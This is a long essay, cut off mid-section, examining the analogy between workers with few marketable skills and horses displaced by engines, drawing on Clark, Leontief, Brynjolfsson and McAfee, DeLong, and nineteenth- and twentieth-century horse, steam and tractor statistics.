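# Will workers with few marketable skills go the way of the horse? The analogy between labour displacement and the replacement of draft animals by engines

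## The argument from horses to workers

Until the early twentieth century, horses ploughed fields and pulled most short-distance traffic in rich countries. Tractors, cars and lorries then replaced them in nearly all of that work, and owners stopped keeping horses they no longer needed. Some economists have asked whether machines could eventually end the demand for human work in the same way, starting with people whose skills already earn them little.

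The economic historian Gregory Clark (2006), in *A Farewell to Alms*, a history of the world economy that Princeton University Press published the following year, gives the argument in its most compact form. The number of working horses in England peaked only in 1901, at 3.25 million, long after the Industrial Revolution. Railways had by then displaced horses from long-distance haulage and steam engines had displaced them from driving machinery, but they still ploughed, pulled wagons over short distances, towed canal boats and worked in the mines. The internal combustion engine ended most of this, and by 1924 fewer than 2 million were at work. There was always a wage, Clark adds, at which all of these horses could have kept their jobs. It was too low to pay for their feed, let alone for breeding new horses to replace them. (Horses draw no wages, of course. Clark means the most that a horse's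 work was worth to its owner.)

In 1821 the economist David Ricardo built a model in which some kinds of labour-saving machinery put people out of work. Later economists noticed that this result depended on his assumption of a fixed subsistence wage. As long as employers can use more labour and less machinery when labour gets cheaper, an extra worker always adds something to output, so if the wage can fall, full employment is always possible at some wage. Clark, responding to this argument, accepts the reasoning but finds it of little practical value, because it gives no assurance about how high that wage will be.

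Workers were not displaced as horses were, although many of their tasks looked just as easy to mechanise. Threshing had taken up as much as a quarter of farm labour, and machines were doing it by the 1860s. Yet unskilled workers' pay rose, even relative to that of skilled workers. Clark attributes this partly to dexterity. People still cleaned hotel rooms, weeded gardens and put hamburgers together because machines did these jobs badly or too expensively. People also have social skills, and a firm whose product is nearly identical to its rival's will pay for a pleasant person who wins customers over. Falling birth rates helped too, by holding down the supply of workers. But Clark warned that if computing kept getting cheaper, even dexterity and social skills might lose their value, leaving a class of people living on the charity of others.

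### Clark's forecast and the replies to it

In August 2009 Clark turned the warning into a forecast in a Washington Post article. A reply on the political site Daily Kos gives its title as "Tax and Spend, or Face the Consequences". Clark wrote that the economic problem of the future would be less about growth than about a steady increase in the number of people with "no marketable skills". Isegoria's *The Economic Problems of the Future* (2009), a blog post, reprints long extracts, including his evidence. Skilled construction workers earned 50 to 100 percent more than labourers before the Industrial Revolution, but only 33 percent more in the United States of 2009. In recent decades, however, average American incomes had roughly doubled while the real earnings of the unskilled had hardly moved, and Clark thought their earning power might already have peaked. He had just completed a complicated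 telephone transaction with an airline without speaking to a human being. He would not guess whether 10 million, 20 million or 100 million people would eventually depend on public support, but he thought the only way to provide for them was to tax the winners.

Dean Baker, an economist, replied the same day on the website of The American Prospect. He pointed out that The Washington Post had repeatedly warned that ageing populations would leave rich countries short of workers, with nobody to change the bedpans of the old. A growing number of people whom nobody wants to hire is a surplus of labour, and Baker argued that a country cannot have a huge surplus and a huge shortage at once. This holds only if workers can do one another's jobs, since a country can lack surgeons and still have many people looking for work. Bedpans are a good example, though, because changing them takes little schooling,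 so an ageing society should want more of the workers Clark expected it to discard. Baker also denied that technology determines how less-educated workers fare. He saw their low pay as largely a political choice, because they have no protection like the immigration rules that shield American professors from equally qualified foreigners who would work for less, or the licensing that does something similar for doctors and lawyers.

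The Daily Kos reply questioned Clark's evidence rather than his logic. It attributed the recent stagnation of low-skill wages to the entry of a billion low-skill workers into world trade, mostly from China and India, and predicted that the effect would fade. Stagnant pay was Clark's main evidence that the long run of gains for unskilled workers was over. If trade caused the stagnation, the airline's telephone system is almost the only evidence left for a turning point in 2009.

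Another reply is that earlier machines also eliminated tasks, and people found other work. Kevin Drum, writing for Mother Jones, calculated that if machines cut the human share of production from 50 to 10 percent while output grows fivefold, the same number of people have work. Drum was less sure that this would continue, because the new jobs of the industrial era needed human judgement, which computers might also come to supply. The human share would then be zero, and no growth in output would create jobs. Reihan Salam, in National Review, thought new jobs would almost certainly appear but might pay very little, which was also the problem for horses.

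### Leontief's tractors

Wassily Leontief, an American economist, had made the comparison decades before Clark. He won the Nobel prize in 1973 for input-output analysis, which traces what each industry buys from the others. Later writers disagree about when he first compared workers to horses. Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *The race between machines and humans*, connect the analogy with a gloomy remark about labour that they date to 1952. The contents page of Scientific American's *Vol 187 Issue 3* (1952) lists Leontief's article "Machines and Man", on whether automatic control would cause widespread unemployment. Neither the remark nor the listing mentions horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the date as 1966, but the only Leontief text in its notes is from 1982.

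The earliest firmly dated text to mention horses in this debate seems to be Leontief (1979), *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, a magazine article that grew out of testimony to the US Congress earlier that year. Between 1870 and the mid-1940s, the average week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours to 42. Leontief regarded this as a benign kind of technological unemployment, because workers took the labour saved by machines as leisure while their pay went up. After the war the week stopped shrinking (it was 41.8 hours in 1977), but machines went on improving. Leontief concluded that further savings would now leave people without jobs, and that the market alone would not start shortening the week again. But he wrote that people "are not horses", because they can reason and, in a democracy, vote.

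Leontief gave the fullest version of the argument in a 1983 chapter for the National Academy of Engineering, which the website Fabius Maximus reprints. He argued that the first industrial revolution raised wages because machines replaced muscle but still needed human minds to guide them. Computers replace mental work, so he expected the same competitive forces to start pushing down both wages and the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. Anyone who works by following specific instructions could, in principle, be replaced. Leontief thought it no more valid to say that a displaced worker is bound to find a job in another industry than to say the same of a horse. Lower pay would only delay the worker's replacement. A farmer could put off buying a tractor by cutting his horses' oats ration, but tractors keep getting better and the ration can fall only so far.

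Leontief proposed sharing out the remaining work through shorter hours and topping up earnings with transfers, meaning income people receive without working for it. To illustrate the politics, he joked that if horses had been able to join the Republican or Democratic Party, Congress could have put 20 million of them out to pasture and charged the cost to the defence budget.

In May 1983, *The New Economy*, a Time magazine cover story (Alexander, 1983), quoted Leontief as saying, "Human workers will go the way of the horse." American unemployment was 10.2 percent. In the same story John Diebold, a consultant who had helped popularize the word "automation", said that such predictions usually come at the bottom of a recession and that nobody remembers them a couple of years later.

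Diebold was right about unemployment. In 1982 Leontief had written of a "chronic increase" in unemployment from one business cycle to the next. Timothy Taylor notes on the blog Conversable Economist that the unemployment rate was above 10 percent from September 1982 to June 1983 and has since stayed at or below 5.5 percent for several long periods. Leontief's own forecast was milder by 1986, when he and Duchin modelled the effects of computers industry by industry and concluded, with a condition attached, that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000.

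The record on pay is less reassuring. According to the LessWrong essay, median real wages did not fall as Leontief had feared, but they also did not rise much above their 1979 level. Taylor thinks Leontief was right to expect more unequal incomes and fewer openings for low-skilled workers. So the forecast was wrong on its main point and more accurate on a lesser one. How much this counts against the analogy is debatable. Horses also remained in use through a long series of inventions before one replaced them, so four decades of continued employment cannot show that people are safe. Those decades do show that the resemblance to horses is not enough to predict when workers would be displaced, if at all.

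### How people differ from horses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that outperform people at nearly all mental work. Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive, but cars and tractors later replaced them, and the horse population collapsed. Bostrom asked whether machine intelligence might do the same to people, and noted that a major difference is that people own capital. Brynjolfsson and McAfee took up the question a year later in a Foreign Affairs article, *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, and the AI researcher Andy Jones returned to it in a 2025 essay.

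Brynjolfsson and McAfee begin by conceding to Leontief that unlimited human wants do not guarantee that there will always be work, as optimists often claim. Wants create jobs for people only if people are needed to satisfy them. Demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century, but that growth did not keep horses in work.

Their strongest reason for expecting human work to survive is that customers sometimes want a human being. People pay to watch other people act and play sport, and they value a coach or a therapist partly for the relationship. Another reason they gave was that for at least the next decade machines would be unable to do everything people do, such as clearing a restaurant table. That was a forecast about technology, and the decade it covered ended in 2025. The preference for human company does not depend on what machines can do, but it is unclear how many people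 could earn a living from it.

The rest of the essay considers what people can do if these defences fail. They can own capital, and so draw an income from the machines that replace them. In many countries they can vote for laws that protect or support them. As a last resort they can revolt. Brynjolfsson and McAfee write that Leontief missed several important differences between people and horses. This is unfair to him on at least one count, because he had discussed voting in 1979 and again in 1983. He had also considered capital ownership in a 1982 passage, quoted by Taylor, about a prosperous Iowa farm family. The family's hours fell over fifty years while its standard of living rose, because it owned the machines that did the work. Taylor responds that something like 90 percent of such a family's neighbours left farming altogether in that time, so ownership protected the owners who stayed.

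### Marginal product, substitutes, complements and subsistence

The analogy rests partly on the economic idea of marginal product, which is the value of the extra output from one more worker, horse or machine. Suppose a third assistant on a Saturday brings a bakery an extra $90 after ingredient costs, and a fourth brings in only another $40. The bakery will pay up to $90 for the third and no more than $40 for the fourth. In a competitive market, marginal product determines pay.

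Leontief used horses to show how badly average output per worker can mislead. If a constant harvest is divided by a falling number of farm horses, each horse seems more productive every year, and the last one would be credited with the whole harvest, even though the harvest needed horses less and less.

A substitute is an input that can replace another, so demand for the other falls when the substitute becomes cheaper or more plentiful. A self-service checkout is a substitute for a cashier. A complement makes another input more useful and raises demand for it, as a better oven does for a baker. Many machines are both. Autor (2015) argues in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs* that automating some tasks raises the value of those that only workers can supply, an effect people miss when they count only the lost tasks. This is the main reason economists give for expecting machines and employment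 to grow together, but it requires that some tasks be left for workers. A general substitute, a machine that can replace a worker or animal in nearly all uses, leaves few or none.

The subsistence wage is the lowest pay on which a person can live. Someone whose rent, food and bus fares come to $70 a day cannot live on a job that pays $50, even if an employer would gladly offer it. The equivalent for a horse is its upkeep, the cost of feed, shelter and care. Clark's remark about breeding also applies to people, because a wage that supports one adult but no children cannot maintain a workforce for more than a generation.

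Workers with few marketable skills are people whose abilities employers will pay little for. The phrase describes their pay, not their worth. It includes many cleaners, kitchen hands, shelf-stackers and farm labourers, as well as people who would look for such work if it paid better. It excludes people who have no job because they are studying or retired. Workers with little schooling are often paid little, but not always, and machines do not always replace the least educated first. Clark remarks that taking integrals proved easier for computers than doing simple things that the most unlearned person can do. By Leontief's test, which is whether a job consists of following specific instructions, a bookkeeper may be more exposed than a gardener.

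Employing a worker also costs more than the wage. Philip Greenspun, a blogger who applied Clark's passage to the American unemployed after the 2008 crash, added the cost of payroll taxes, health insurance, possible lawsuits and the damage a careless employee can do, such as letting a virus into the company's network. Because of these costs and a legal minimum wage, an employer may turn away a person whose work, unlike that of the displaced horses, is worth more than bare subsistence.

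### Four conditions

Horses lost their place because four things were true of them at the same time.

1. General substitution: engines could replace them in nearly all of their uses, so an animal that lost its work on the road had no other trade to go to.
2. Pay below upkeep: the value of a horse's work fell below the cost of keeping it.
3. No other income: a horse owned nothing and had no claim on anyone, and it ate only if an owner chose to feed it.
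4. No say in the outcome: horses could not vote, bargain or rebel, and the decision belonged entirely to people with other interests.

The argument applies to people only to the extent that each of these conditions does, so it may apply to some people and not others. Whether a person can live by working depends on both general substitution and pay below upkeep. If machines replace people in only some uses, displaced workers can move to the rest, perhaps for less money. If machines can do everything but human work still earns more than it costs to live, people stay employed but may be poor. Economists who reject the analogy mostly rely on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is worse at every task has one at which they give up the least. This implies that everyone has something useful to do, but not that it pays any particular amount. Even general substitution has exceptions.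 According to the LessWrong essay, horses kept the jobs that require a horse, such as racing and pony rides, which are comparable to Brynjolfsson and McAfee's examples of coaches and actors.

Humans differ most from horses on the other two conditions, which decide what becomes of people who cannot live by working. People have savings, relatives, pensions and legal claims on the state, though not equally. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of every known society has owned almost nothing, generally little more than 5 percent of total wealth. A shareholder who loses a job may hardly notice the lost income, but a cleaner who does has to rely on family or on transfers, whose size is a political decision. Workers with few marketable skills could therefore find themselves without other income unless they have some say in the outcome. Leontief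 was confident that voters could get from Congress what horses could not. His confidence rested on democratic institutions, so displaced workers in countries without free elections have much less reason to share it.

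## Why horse numbers grew during the age of steam

The steam engine that Thomas Newcomen introduced in 1712 to pump water out of English coal mines turned only about 0.5 percent of the energy in its coal into useful work. In *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, the economist Brad DeLong (2026) gives the same figure for 1750, 2 percent for James Watt's engines of 1800, 10 percent for 1850 and 20 percent for 1900. Efficiency therefore rose fortyfold between 1750 and 1900, an average of about 28 percent a decade. Growth was fastest between 1800 and 1850, at 38 percent a decade, and slowed to 15 percent a decade after that.

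These figures describe the best engines of each period, and other sources differ a little. Visualizing Energy's *Maximum efficiencies of engines and turbines, 1700-2000* puts Watt's engines at 2 to 3 percent and steam engines at 25 percent by the early twentieth century. According to MIT News, the best engines were still only about 3 percent efficient when the French engineer Sadi Carnot analysed them in the 1820s, so most of the gain before 1850 would have come in about 25 years. Horse numbers rose for nearly all of the nineteenth century, although on any of these figures the improvement in engines alone would suggest a steady decline.

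### The work horses lost

Watt marketed his engines as replacements for horses. According to DeLong, Watt watched a mill horse walk in a circle of 12-foot radius 2.4 times a minute and judged that it pulled with a force of 180 pounds. That comes to about 543 foot-pounds of work per second, which was rounded up to 550 to give the unit "horsepower". Mine and mill owners could use this unit to work out how many horses an engine could replace. Engines did replace horses in this kind of stationary work. By the 1850s, according to Chicago Public Library's *Working Horses, Continued*, horses were becoming obsolete as a source of stationary power in Chicago.

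Railways quickly displaced horses from long-distance travel. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester. The railway between the two cities opened that September, and by early 1831 only four coaches were left. Two years later there was one. *A horse-drawn society?*, from the history blog richardjohnbr (2008), also describes Doncaster, a town where coaches changed horses. Doncaster had 258 horses in 1839 and 60 in 1845, after five years of railway links, and property there lost 25 to 30 percent of its value.

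Many people generalised from cases like these. Mitsuda (2018), in *Incapacitated horses, traffic policing and spectator morals in late Victorian London*, writes that contemporaries confidently expected railways to make horses surplus across Europe. One leading coach owner thought "annihilation" was the right word for what the railways had done. But in April 1839 another, George Sherman, said there would be as much work for horses as ever, because so many omnibuses and cabs were appearing on the streets. His prediction held for the next sixty years.

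### Traffic to and from the stations

A locomotive can run only on rails, and few customers live or work beside them. The historian F. M. L. Thompson wrote that without carriages and carts the railways would have been "like stranded whales". Ann Norton Greene makes the same argument about the United States in *Horses at Work*. As The Wilson Quarterly's *Animal Power* (2009) summarises it, steam engines had so little mobility that they needed millions of horses to complement them. Access Magazine (2016) calls the railroad as much a complement to horses as a substitute for them, since horses collected and delivered nearly everything that went by train.

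Philadelphia had further reasons to use horses. According to The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia, the city at first banned steam engines from its centre for fear of fires and explosions, so horses pulled the railway cars from the city limits to the downtown depots. Different lines also ended at different depots, so passengers and goods had to travel through the streets between them.

The railway companies became large horse owners. The number of horses British railways owned for cartage and shunting wagons peaked at 27,826 in 1913, according to Jane Badger Books' *The Saving of the Railway Horse*. In 1924, the largest British railway company still had about 10,000 horses and about 10,000 locomotives, according to an extract from the historian David Edgerton posted on a blog in 2008.

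Feeder traffic alone may not have made up for the work horses lost to the railways. Suppose horses haul goods 30 miles by road between two towns, roughly the distance from Liverpool to Manchester. A railway opens, and horses now haul each load only 3 miles in total, to one station and from the other. Each ton now needs a tenth of the horse work, so horses on this route lose work unless traffic grows at least tenfold. Some of the new traffic was goods that nobody would have sent by wagon, but a tenfold increase would be very large. The growth of the towns at either end probably mattered at least as much as feeder traffic.

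London had 600 omnibuses in 1839 and 1,300 in 1850, according to a later version of the richardjohnbr essay. Each needed 11 horses a day, so the omnibuses of 1850 would have employed about 14,000 horses. Cabs, then a new kind of light carriage for hire, increased from 12 in 1823 to more than 4,400 in the 1840s. A survey of how Londoners got to work in 1854 found that 88,000 took an omnibus, 54,000 took a suburban train and 400,000 walked. The walkers were potential passengers for any service that was cheap enough, and for several decades only horse-drawn vehicles could offer one on the streets.

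Rising incomes added to the demand for horses. American output per person roughly quadrupled between 1800 and 1900, and more trade meant more deliveries. Access Magazine reports that the number of teamsters, the drivers of horse-drawn wagons, rose 328 percent in ten major American cities between 1870 and 1900, while population rose 105 percent.

Horse prices also went up. In 1867 the London and South Western Railway paid £44 10s for a type of horse that cost it £54 17s in 1872, an increase of 23 percent. This is one buyer over five years, but a rise in prices alongside a rise in numbers suggests that people wanted more horses. If numbers had grown only because horses had become cheaper to breed, prices should have fallen.

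Horses could also change jobs easily, which helped their numbers grow. Gordon's *The Horse World of London* (1893) describes a hire firm whose 2,500 horses pulled omnibuses, biscuit vans, wedding carriages and fire engines. The firm might make a badly behaved carriage horse pull a bus for a year, and keep it on the buses if it didn't improve. A displaced coach horse needed little retraining to pull a cab, whereas many people who lost a trade to machines, such as hand-loom weavers, found it much harder to move to other work.

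### What the horse counts include

Writers on this subject tend to cite the same few totals, and some of these totals do not measure quite what they seem to. The table lists the main series.

| Series | Earlier figure | Later figure | Growth | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British horses in commercial passenger transport | 103,000 (1851) | 464,000 (1901) | 4.5-fold | Excludes private carriages |
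| British horses pulling freight vehicles | 161,000 (1851) | 702,000 (1901) | 4.4-fold | Road freight only |
| British farm horses | 940,000 (1871) | 1,089,000 (1901) | 1.2-fold | Excludes town horses and unbroken young animals |
| US horses and mules | 4.3 million (1840) | 27.5 million (1910) | 6.4-fold | Farms only in 1840, all animals in 1910 |
| London horses | 11,000 (1800) | 200,000 (1900) | 18-fold | One historian's estimates |

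The British transport figures, which are Thompson's estimates, show that the growth came mostly on the roads, where horses worked alongside the railways. Farm horses increased by only 16 percent in thirty years, according to the figures for the later decades in A Vision of Britain through Time's *Generalised Categories for Horses as reported by the Agricultural Census*. Some of the earlier growth on English farms came from farmers replacing oxen with horses, which had nothing to do with steam. Collins traces this change in *The latter-day history of the draught ox in England*.

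These series also help to explain Clark's figure of 3.25 million working horses in 1901. Clark assigns it to England, but *Working Animals* gives the same number for Britain and puts half of them on farms. The agricultural census total is about 1.5 million only if it includes some 420,000 "other horses" as well as those at work on the land. The Great Britain Historical GIS Project's *Agricultural Census Horse Categories for 1900-10* indicates that these others were young animals not yet broken to harness. Adding Thompson's commercial horses brings the total to about 2.7 million, and private carriage horses and pit ponies could account for most of the rest. So 3.25 million is probably close to the number of all horses in Britain, including several hundred thousand too young to work.

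The Victorian Web takes the American totals from Greene, who used census data. The US Department of Agriculture's livestock series covers animals "on farms" from 1840, so the 1840 total seems to leave out town horses, which the 1910 total includes. The department's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925) lists 3.18 million horses off farms in 1910, when there were about 24 million horses and mules on farms. Counting only animals on farms in both years reduces the increase from 6.4-fold to 5.6-fold. The human population grew 5.4-fold over the same seventy years, from 17 million to 92 million, so the number of horses and mules on farms grew only slightly faster.

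The early counts missed town horses, which weakens the claim, often made about this period, that horses multiplied faster than people. A talk on the website of PSPA draws that conclusion from a rise from one horse for every five Americans in 1860 to one for every three in 1910. Some of that rise probably comes from the missing town horses. Even so, horse numbers kept pace with a fast-growing population through seventy years of railways and steam-powered factories, so horses were far from being displaced. Steam engines also hardly competed with most of these animals. In 1900, 86.8 percent of American horses lived on farms and ranges, according to Roberts in *Appendix IV Number And Value Of Horses*.

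Mitsuda cites the historian Ralph Turvey's estimates that London had 11,000 horses in 1800, over 70,000 by mid-century and 200,000 in 1900. London had about a million people in 1801, so the city went from roughly one horse for every 90 people to one for every 20. Contemporary counts vary widely. Gordon wrote in 1893 that over 300,000 horses worked London's roads. *Some Facts About London Working-Horses*, published in a New Zealand newspaper the following year, gave only 80,000, but it left out carriage and riding horses. It listed 45,000 on omnibuses, trams and cabs, close to the 50,000 that London Transport Museum's *Public transport in Victorian London* gives for public transport. In 1910, *London's 110,000 Horses*, in the motor trade journal Commercial Motor, repeated a figure of 450,000 for about 1905, which is more than double Turvey's estimate and made the recent switch to motors look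 more dramatic. The number of horses certainly grew over the century, but the size of the peak is uncertain by a factor of two.

### Why steam failed on farms

Farms had the most horses, so a steam engine that worked well in the fields would have done horses more harm than the railway did. Engineers were building steam engines for field work by the 1870s, but most farms could not use them. William White (2008), in *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, describes steam traction engines that could move under their own power and pull very heavy loads. They weighed more than 30,000 pounds before anyone filled them with water, and in all but the driest soils they tended to sink into the mud and stop. They were also mechanically complicated, and there was a constant danger that the boiler would explode. (This was a lasting problem. A page from Leipzig University mentions an antique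 ploughing engine that blew up in Ohio in 2001.)

American manufacturers made fewer than 2,000 of these engines a year in the 1890s and about 4,000 a year in the following decade, when the country had millions of farms. Steam was used for threshing because people could bring the grain to a stationary machine, but it was harder to use for ploughing because a plough has to cross the field. According to White, the power that horses supplied on farms grew much faster than the power of steam engines.

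Ploughing was the job most worth mechanising. It took an estimated 60 percent of the power that a wheat grower needed in a year, and many farmers kept one or two extra horses just for it. But a machine that could only plough would replace only those extra horses, because the rest of the team still had to pull the planter, the mower and the reaper. For a farm with three or four animals, that saving was small compared with the price of a steam engine.

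Farm work began to be mechanised long before it was motorised, so other farm machines raised the demand for horses. Ploughs, harrows, mowers and reapers all needed a team to pull them. According to the University of Pennsylvania's summary of Greene's book, mechanisation widened the range of tasks that required horsepower across American industry, and horses supplied that power for most of the century.

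Engine efficiency measures how much work an engine gets out of its coal, so it is a poor guide to whether engines could replace horses on farms. An engine could double its efficiency and still be too heavy for wet ground. To replace a horse, it also had to be small enough for an ordinary farm and nimble enough to work between rows of growing corn.

### Coal or horse

In March 2026 the journalist Annie Lowrey asked readers of The Atlantic whether they were coal or a horse. DeLong, whom she had interviewed, developed the comparison in his essay. Better steam engines got more work out of each ton of coal, which made coal more valuable to factory owners and enriched the people who mined it. The same engines could replace horses. A worker is like coal if new technology makes their output cheaper and customers then buy much more of it. A worker is like a horse if the technology can do the job without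 them.

The English economist William Stanley Jevons made the coal part of this argument in *The Coal Question* (1865), where he called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect economical engines to reduce coal use. He reasoned, according to Michigan Public (2025), that greater efficiency lowers the cost of running a machine, so people run more machines for longer. Economists now call this the Jevons paradox.

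Whether more efficient engines increase coal use depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. If coal is the only cost of running an engine and its price per ton stays the same, doubling efficiency halves the cost of a given amount of pumping. Coal use then rises by half if customers want three times as much pumping, but falls by a quarter if they want only one and a half times as much. With a constant elasticity *ε*, raising efficiency by a factor of *e* changes coal use by a factor of *e* to the power *ε* − 1, so coal use rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. With DeLong's fortyfold improvement, an elasticity of 1.5 means about 6.3 times as much coal, and an elasticity of 0.5 means about a sixth as much.

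DeLong adds that demand cannot stay so responsive forever. If the elasticity stayed above 1, people would spend more in total on a thing as it got cheaper, until it took up their whole budget. The paradox also requires valuable new uses to exist. Fortune (2026) raises this point against the economist Torsten Slok, who predicted that cheaper legal, consulting and financial services would follow the pattern of coal. Steam engines opened up new uses for coal, but nobody can be sure that cheaper legal advice will find new uses too.

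Breeders sold more horses through most of the nineteenth century, and the one set of prices above was rising, so DeLong's claim that steam would make a horse breeder poor does not fit the steam engine itself. Steam replaced horses in mills and on long-distance coach routes, but horses gained work pulling delivery carts, cabs and omnibuses. Until about 1900 they were in much the same position as coal. A version of Jevons's rule even applied to them, because the railway reduced the horse work in each long journey and total horse work still grew.

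Lowrey allows for such mixtures in people, who can be coal in one occupation and horses in another. DeLong thinks occupations that can use AI as a complement, such as software engineering, will look like coal in the short to medium run, but that over longer periods any set of tasks may become horse-like as basic needs are met and substitutes improve. The history of horses supports the possibility of this shift better than his remark about breeders does, since horses went from one position to the other within a generation.

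### A century of growth as a forecast

In the nineteenth century, steam replaced horses completely in several large uses, but total demand for horses still rose. The averages don't show the losers, such as the coach horses of Doncaster, but they do show that machines can take over some tasks for decades without reducing total demand for whoever used to do them.

The growth in horse numbers, though, was nearly useless for forecasting. British freight horses increased from 702,000 in 1901 to 832,000 in 1911, so even a careful observer with up-to-date national figures would have seen no sign of the coming decline. Changes in the garages and stables were better evidence. Commercial Motor reported in 1910 that London's largest omnibus company was disposing of 60 horses a week, and predicted that nearly all the city's omnibus horses would be gone within about two years. As a motor industry paper,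 it had an obvious interest in saying so, but it was considering whether the new machines could do the jobs that horses still had. By 1915, according to Working Animals, London's horse buses had disappeared.

Horses had kept those jobs because steam engines were heavy, needed rails or firm ground, and carried dangerous boilers. None of these obstacles was permanent, but no one could have predicted how soon they would be overcome from the number of horses or the efficiency of steam engines. American farms had more horses and mules in 1915 than ever before, and lost most of them over the next fifty years. Similarly, people's long record of finding new work doesn't show how close a general substitute for human workers is.

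## How tractors and motor vehicles replaced the horse

Petrol tractors needed no boiler, but the early ones were still heavy. Those that companies began selling in 1902 weighed 20,000 to 30,000 pounds, according to White, and were of little more use to most farms than steam engines. Cars and lorries could take over town work much sooner, so engines replaced horses in American towns decades before they did on farms.

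In *Reshaping the Landscape*, the economic historians Olmstead and Rhode (2001) trace both declines using farm censuses, yearly government figures on animals, tractors and prices, and studies of farm power that agricultural researchers published at the time. They cite estimates that the number of horses and mules off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925, a drop of 89 percent in fifteen years. The 1925 figure is less certain than the others. Time magazine still assumed about then that there were 1.8 million city horses, but it called this "the usual number", so it may have been repeating an older count.

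The number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960. Horses alone peaked earlier, at 21.4 million at the start of 1915, and declined every year afterward, while the number of mules kept rising until 1925, according to a 1944 newspaper item, *Show Less Horses*. The number of animals old enough to work (three and over) did not peak until 1923, at 20.7 million, because colts from the last good breeding years were still growing up.

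| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 3.6% | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 13.5% | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 23.1% | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 46.9% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 3.0 million | 72.3% | 97% |

The animal counts are from USDA's *Horses and Mules*, a table in the 1959 farm census that also includes donkeys. The other columns are from Olmstead and Rhode. Tractors supplied most of the power long before they outnumbered the animals, since one tractor can do the work of several horses. The 1954 census counted 4.69 million tractors and about 4.1 million horses and mules (Southeast AgNet, 2026).

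Total pulling power on American farms grew from 19.5 million horsepower in 1910 to 89.3 million in 1960, although the area of harvested cropland hardly changed. Animals supplied all of this power in 1910 but only 3 million horsepower in 1960. Growing demand had kept horses in work during the age of steam, but this time tractors met all of the increase.

### From ploughing machine to general substitute

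The Fordson, which Ford introduced in 1917, was the first mass-produced tractor. By then typical tractor weights had fallen to between 2,000 and 6,000 pounds and prices to below $1,000. A wartime shortage of horses helped the Fordson's early sales, and in 1922 Ford cut its price from $625 to $395. It ploughed well and could pull a mower or a reaper, but it sat too low to drive through growing corn without ruining the crop.

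This mattered because corn and cotton are row crops, which farmers had to weed several times a season by pulling a cultivator between the rows. Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, cites a 1922 study that found tractors of this type could do 77 percent of the field operations in growing common grains, but only 38 percent of those in row crops. The study estimated that five or six horses could run a whole corn farm, and that a farm with a tractor still needed four to six for the jobs the tractor couldn't do. A tractor would therefore replace two horses at most, and possibly none. Gross concludes that tractors of this generation could not have replaced horses on corn farms at any price.

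International Harvester, the largest maker of farm machinery, solved the problem with the Farmall. Olmstead and Rhode date it to 1924, when the company built 214 prototypes, and commercial sales began the following year. The Farmall stood high off the ground, and farmers could adjust the width between its wheels to fit the rows. It could plough, cultivate and harvest. Ford had no comparable project. International Harvester's executives had voted in 1921 to stop funding the Farmall, and it survived only on money that the firm's president had set aside.

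Other improvements took over other jobs:

- The power take-off, which International Harvester offered from 1922, is a shaft that carries power from the tractor's engine straight to the machine behind it. Earlier harvesting machines drew their power from a wheel rolling along the ground, whether a horse or a tractor was pulling them.
- Deere's power lift of 1927 raised the plough or cultivator at the end of each row, which the farmer had previously done by hand.
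- Rubber tyres, available from 1932, made tractors useful for hauling loads along roads and between scattered fields, work that farmers had still given to horses. In some uses they also raised pulling efficiency by as much as half. Within six years, 95 percent of new American tractors had them.
- The three-point hitch, which the Irish inventor Harry Ferguson spent almost twenty years perfecting and Ford adopted in the late 1930s, kept a plough level as it crossed uneven ground.

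Tractors also became more reliable. Roy Bainer, an agricultural engineer and early tractor owner, recalled that before better air filters became available, his machines lost power and needed valve work within a year. General-purpose tractors like the Farmall rose from 38 percent of sales in 1935 to 85 percent in 1940. Olmstead and Rhode judge that by the early 1940s, most farms no longer needed horses for anything.

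Farm records from the Midwest support this account of tractors changing from a partial substitute for horses to a general one. Gross compared counties by the crops they grew. Between 1925 and 1930, tractor ownership rose by an extra 0.4 percentage points for every additional percent of a county's farmland in wheat, and the amount of corn made no difference. Between 1930 and 1940 the pattern reversed, and tractors spread where farmers grew corn. The result holds when Gross allows for farm size, local prices, credit, government relief and the Dust Bowl. A mechanical corn harvester arrived in the same period, so the Farmall design cannot explain all of the later spread, but farmers kept horses longer where tractors could do fewer jobs.

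Olmstead and Rhode tested how much cost and farm size mattered, using data from 48 states in eight census years from 1920 to 1959. Large farms were more likely to buy tractors, but owning a tractor also led farmers to take on more land, so Olmstead and Rhode estimated the two effects together. The growth of farms explained about 8 percent of the rise in tractor ownership (measured as the logarithm of the ratio of farms with tractors to farms without). The fall in tractor and fuel costs relative to farm wages explained another 22 percent. Most of the rest came from changes between censuses that affected every state at once, which would include better designs, the spread of information and other factors. This share is a residual, so it does not measure the effect of design directly, though it fits well with Gross's evidence.

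### Why farmers kept both

In 1940, 53 percent of American farms had horses or mules and no tractor, 18.6 percent had both, and only 4.5 percent had a tractor and no animals. About four-fifths of tractor owners therefore still kept animals. The remaining quarter of farms had neither, and many of them probably hired a neighbour or a contractor. The number of working animals had peaked seventeen years earlier, and tractors already supplied nearly two-thirds of the power, so the ownership figures understated how far tractors had replaced horses.

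One reason for the overlap is that many tractors couldn't yet do every job, so farmers could keep fewer horses but still needed some. An Iowa study, *Horses, tractors and farm equipment*, found that on larger farms, using a tractor in the busy seasons let the owner keep a smaller team and work each horse for more hours a year. The other reason involves prices, starting with what a horse cost to keep.

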